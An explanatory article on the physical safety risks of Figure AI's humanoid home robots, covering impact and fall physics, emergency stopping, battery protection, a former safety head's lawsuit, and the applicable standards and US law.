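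Figure's own promotional videos give some reason for that suspicion. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026) summarises an October 2026 Forbes profile of Adcock. In June, Figure released a video of four robots at BMW's factory. BMW told Forbes that only one of them had done any actual work, and Figure had sent between five and ten employees to help the filming go smoothly. The robots' work at BMW was real, but the video would have given viewers an exaggerated idea of its scale.

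Forbes concluded that the gap between what the robots can do and what Adcock says they will do next "remains wide". Adcock told the magazine he was very confident of reaching a goal he had set at the start of the year. He wanted a robot to do a long, continuous job in a home it had never entered, such as washing a basket of laundry from start to finish or making scrambled eggs. The September trial included no cooking and covered only the last part of the laundry, with four towels.

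## Could the robots injure people at home?

A robot about the size and weight of an adult can hurt people. It could hit someone with a fast-moving arm, trap a finger in a joint, fall on a child, catch fire, or do a chore dangerously, for instance by leaving a hot pan within a toddler's reach. Each of these hazards needs its own precautions, because padding that softens a blow wouldn't stop the robot from leaving a pan in the wrong place.

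### Blows, trapped fingers and dangerous mistakes

The harm from a blow depends on how much energy the limb carries and how abruptly it stops. A robot's forearm and hand, with an effective mass of 3 kilograms, would carry 6 joules if they hit someone at 2 metres a second. If they stopped within 2 millimetres, as they might against bone, the average force would be 3,000 newtons, about the weight of a 300-kilogram object. Padding that let them slow down over 2 centimetres would reduce the average force to 300 newtons. Speed matters even more than mass, because an arm moving twice as fast carries four times the energy.

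Trapping can injure a person at much lower speeds than a blow, because someone whose finger is caught in a robot's closing elbow joint cannot recoil, and the motor may keep pushing. People can also get caught in furniture that the robot moves, such as the drawer that a Figure robot closed with its hip in the dishwasher video.

A robot can also move exactly as its software directs and still injure someone. It might drop a tea towel on a lit hob or spill boiling water while carrying it past a child. Limits on force would not prevent these accidents, since neither requires much force. Helix learns largely from examples of people doing chores, and ordinary housework contains few near-accidents to learn from. Mistakes with towels or toys are usually harmless, but Adcock wants a robot to make scrambled eggs, and a mistake with a hot pan could burn someone.

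### Why a balancing robot is hard to stop

When someone presses the emergency stop on a typical factory robot arm, the controls cut power to the motors and brakes hold the joints still. The arm stays up because its base is bolted down. A humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance, so it falls when the power is cut. Locking its joints would not prevent this, because a robot stopped in mid-stride would be off balance and topple.

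Sacra lists Figure 03's weight as 61 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall would release roughly 540 joules (61 × 9.8 × 0.9), the same energy as a 5.5-kilogram weight dropped from 10 metres. A person underneath would absorb only part of this energy, and a robot whose knees folded would land less violently than one that toppled stiffly. In a stiff fall, the head of a robot 1.7 metres tall would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour.

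Engineers could instead have the robot crouch or sit down before the power goes off. This takes time and requires working sensors, computers and motors. If one of those caused the emergency, the controlled stop might fail. Neither option is good if, for example, the robot is crushing someone's hand against a worktop. Cutting the power may release the hand but make the robot fall on the person.

The industry knows about the problem. In January 2025, heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* reported that humanoids had nothing like the familiar emergency stop button. Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace* reported that Melonee Wise, then at the rival robot maker Agility Robotics, had said there was no "easy stop" for Tesla's Optimus.

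In September 2025, Rodney Brooks, who doubts that robots can learn dexterity from video, advised people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. He was concerned about the robot falling and about the energy it puts into its legs when it stumbles and tries to stay upright. Small humanoids can give a misleading impression of the danger from full-size ones. A robot half as tall, with the same proportions, would have an eighth of the mass and half as far to fall, so it would land with a sixteenth of the energy.

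Brooks, a long-standing sceptic of humanoids, called the idea of them as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" in February 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*. His 3-metre distance is a rule of thumb, not a limit derived from injury data. Following it would make a robot much less useful, because few kitchens are big enough to stay that far away. A cautious household could run the robot only in empty rooms or while everyone is out.

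### What Figure changed in Figure 03

Figure added foam to Figure 03 where the robot could pinch someone, and covered the robot in soft textiles instead of hard machined parts. The foam should make pinches less harmful, and it will soften a blow from any part it covers. Fabric alone cushions very little, though it does cover hard edges. Figure did not say how thick the foam is or how much it reduces the force of an impact.

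The 9% cut in mass reduces the energy of a fall by 9%, from about 590 joules to 540 if the centre of mass is equally high. But a blow from a moving limb could carry more energy than before, because Figure says the new actuators, the motor units that drive the joints, can move twice as fast. A limb 9% lighter and moving at double the speed would carry about 3.6 times as much energy. Figure presents the extra speed as an advantage for commercial work. It could set a lower speed limit for homes, but does not appear to have announced one.

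Figure has given far more detail about the battery, which stores several times as much energy as a typical electric bicycle's. The main danger is thermal runaway, in which a damaged or overheated cell generates heat faster than it can lose it and sets off the cells around it. Figure AI's *F.03 Battery Development* describes several protections. Electronics guard against overcharging, overheating and short circuits, and the wires between cells act as fuses. If a cell fails anyway, an insulating compound slows the spread of heat, and a special vent keeps flames inside the pack.

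Figure tested the battery pack's fire safety by heating a cell until it went into thermal runaway, and reported that no flames escaped. It also says the pack can survive a 1-metre drop onto concrete at any angle, which is useful because the robot carries the battery in its torso and may fall. However, only one cell failed in the fire test, and a fall downstairs might damage several.

Padding and battery protection reduce the harm from an accident, but they don't make the robot less likely to fall or mishandle a hot pan. Those risks depend mostly on its software and sensors. Figure 03's wider camera view could help it detect a child or a dog, but Figure does not appear to have published how reliably it detects them.

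### Robert Gruendel's lawsuit

Much of what the public knows about possible injuries from Figure's robots comes from a disputed lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued Figure on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He claims the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

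Gruendel, who had worked on safety at Amazon, officially started at Figure in October 2024. In his complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, he alleges that he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his first safety plan, but allegedly told him they disliked written product requirements. In early 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel says that he drew up another plan and that Adcock skipped the meeting about it, then ignored a shorter version.

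Gruendel alleges that in tests in July 2025, Figure 02 moved at "super-human speed" and hit with more than twenty times the force at which people begin to feel pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The claim is physically plausible, since a few thousand newtons can fracture a skull and even the slow forearm in the earlier example reaches 3,000 newtons against a hard surface. But press accounts of the complaint do not give the measured forces or identify which part of the robot struck the sensor. It is also unclear whether Figure 02 ever moved that fast in normal work.

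According to the complaint, a malfunctioning robot also punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing beside it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* lists a further allegation that a robot came within two feet (60 centimetres) of kicking someone in the head. If these accounts are accurate, they are more worrying than the impact test, because they would show robots making dangerous movements that nobody intended.

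Gruendel says he responded by pressing for an emergency stop to protect employees working near the robots. He says Figure cooperated at first, then dropped the plan to certify the emergency stop. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that Gruendel also alleges Figure removed another safety feature in August 2025 because Edelberg disliked how it looked.

Gruendel says he presented Figure's investors with a detailed safety plan that helped persuade them to invest, and that Edelberg later cut it back substantially. Gruendel allegedly warned Figure's leaders that the cuts "could be interpreted as fraudulent". The complaint does not appear to come from any investor.

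Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, after he had made a series of written complaints. A spokesperson told CNBC that the reason was "poor performance" and called his allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says that Figure cited a "change in business direction" at the time, and that he had received a good review and a $10,000 raise weeks earlier. If he can prove this, it would weaken Figure's explanation for firing him, but it would not prove that his measurements were right.

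Gruendel is asking for damages and a jury trial, according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025). In early December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that none of his claims had been tested at trial. There appear to be no public reports of a ruling, settlement or counterclaim. Defendants in federal court normally have to respond within weeks or a few months, so Figure has probably filed an answer or asked the judge to dismiss the case, but the press does not seem to have reported its arguments.

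Even a verdict for Gruendel would provide little direct evidence about the robot that Figure now wants to put in homes, because he tested Figure 02, which has harder surfaces and different actuators. Figure announced on 30 September 2026, in *F.02 Decommission* (2026), that it was retiring that model. It trained some of the robots to jump into molten steel at a Finnish foundry, partly to protect its proprietary hardware. It is unclear whether Figure kept any that an outside expert could use to repeat the impact tests.

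### Safety standards

The published standard that best fits a home humanoid is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), from the International Organization for Standardization. It sets requirements for the safe design of personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots", and for protective measures and user instructions. It is still current, but it was published long before companies were preparing to sell full-size walking humanoids to families.

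ISO's replacement standard for service robots, *Robotics*, had reached a final draft by June 2026 but was still unpublished. It will cover both personal and commercial use and base its requirements on the conditions in which robots and people touch.

The most developed limits on the force of that contact come from factories where people work beside robot arms. Germany's statutory accident insurers helped to develop them. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that the limits cover impact, clamping force and pressure on different areas of the body. Depending on the risk of a collision, they correspond either to the point where pressure becomes painful or to the onset of minor injuries such as swelling or a small bruise. A blow at twenty times the pain threshold would far exceed these limits.

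The limits are less suited to homes. They were written for workplaces, where the people are adults who know a robot is there. A home may have a toddler, whose head is roughly level with a humanoid's hands. The limits also don't cover how to keep a robot from falling over.

ISO is addressing balance in a separate *Robotics* standard, ISO 25785-1, for "dynamically stable" robots, which need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. It was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to completion in mid-2028. Adcock hopes to have a robot doing hours of chores in any home about a year earlier. The standard will cover only industrial settings, though its solutions for stopping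 and falling could be useful in homes.

### What US law requires before a sale

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The United States has no general system for approving consumer products before they go on sale, and it appears to have no federal safety rule specifically for household humanoids. Figure must still meet rules for particular components. For instance, its radio equipment needs federal authorisation, and lithium batteries must pass the UN38.3 transport tests before companies can ship them.

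Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer that learns of a defect in a product already on the market must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if the defect could create a substantial risk of injury, even if nobody has been hurt. The commission can then seek a recall. The blog Failure First therefore goes too far in arguing that a company in Figure's position faces no mandatory reporting or regulatory review until a robot injures someone. People injured by a defective robot can sue under state law. In California they may not have to prove negligence, and leasing the robot instead of selling it would probably not protect Figure.

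These rules give Figure a strong financial reason to make its robots safe, but they mostly apply once a robot is in a home. Before then, families would have to rely on Figure's own tests and any certification it chose to obtain.

In January 2025, Gruendel announced that Figure had agreed a plan with an independent laboratory to certify three parts of its robot to industrial standards: the battery, the electrical system and the safety controls. As far as the public record shows, Figure has since published certification details only for the battery. Figure says on its launch page for Figure 03 that the battery has passed UN38.3, which it would need for shipping anyway. The battery's status under UL2271, a more demanding standard with 23 main tests, is less clear. Figure's battery post describes that certification as "in process" in one place, but its conclusion calls the battery "certified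 to a UL safety standard".

Gruendel also announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety to test how steadily the robots stood and walked, how well they recognised people and animals, and how they moved to avoid injuring them. Figure promised quarterly reports that would include a list of failures. Gruendel posted an update in June 2025 praising the battery's safety, but Figure does not appear to have published the promised lists, or any measurements of how hard Figure 03 can hit or squeeze a person.
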